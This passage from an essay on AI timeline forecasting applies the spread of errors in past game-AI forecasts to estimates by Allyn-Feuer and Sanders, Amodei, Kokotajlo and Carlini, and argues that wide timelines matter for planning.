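One could object that a range of several decades is uninformative because almost any outcome will fit it. Muehlhauser's version nearly has this problem. His rule requires at least a 30% chance that AI takes more than 30 years and at least a 30% chance that it takes less than 100, and many different opinions satisfy both conditions.

Ranges based on the record of errors are more demanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of general AI by 2043, by their strict definition, at 0.4%. They multiplied their probability estimates for ten conditions that all had to be met, including a 60% chance of finding the right algorithms and a 16% chance of making them cheap enough to run. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number, but argue that every condition is necessary.

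Their forecast looked 20 years ahead. With errors like those of all dated game forecasts, a 0.4% chance of arrival within 20 years implies a central estimate of about 300 years:

20 × 15.3 ≈ 306

On the same bell curve as before, a forecast has a 0.4% chance of missing by a factor of 15.3 or more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not claim that the wait would be centuries. They could reply that they know more about chips and robots than Simon knew about chess, and that their ten estimates already include their uncertainty. But someone who finds a 300-year wait implausible and thinks forecasts of general AI are no more accurate than forecasts about games should give its arrival by 2043 a much higher chance than 0.4%.

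Confident forecasts of near dates also become somewhat less likely to be right. In February 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027," and almost certainly no later than 2030. If his forecast centered on a date two years away, the same bell curve gives about a 15% chance that it comes after 2030. Elon Musk was even more confident. According to jessicata, he said in 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure."

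The calculation lowers Amodei's confidence less than a skeptic might hope, because it uses his central date. Game forecasts can show how far to spread probability around a date, but not whether that date should be 2027 or 2045, which requires evidence about AI itself.

A wide range also gives several outcomes substantial probability, which matters to anyone making plans. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord compares officials who pick whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

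Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who used to be deeply skeptical of language models, holds a similar view. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that he would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if they had improved only in "normal" ways after five years. His forecast could be wrong, because it gives real weight to both outcomes, and someone sure of either would plan differently.

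People can agree on a wide range of timelines and still disagree about how to plan for them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepted Ord's apparent thesis about probabilities but still thought most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives soon.
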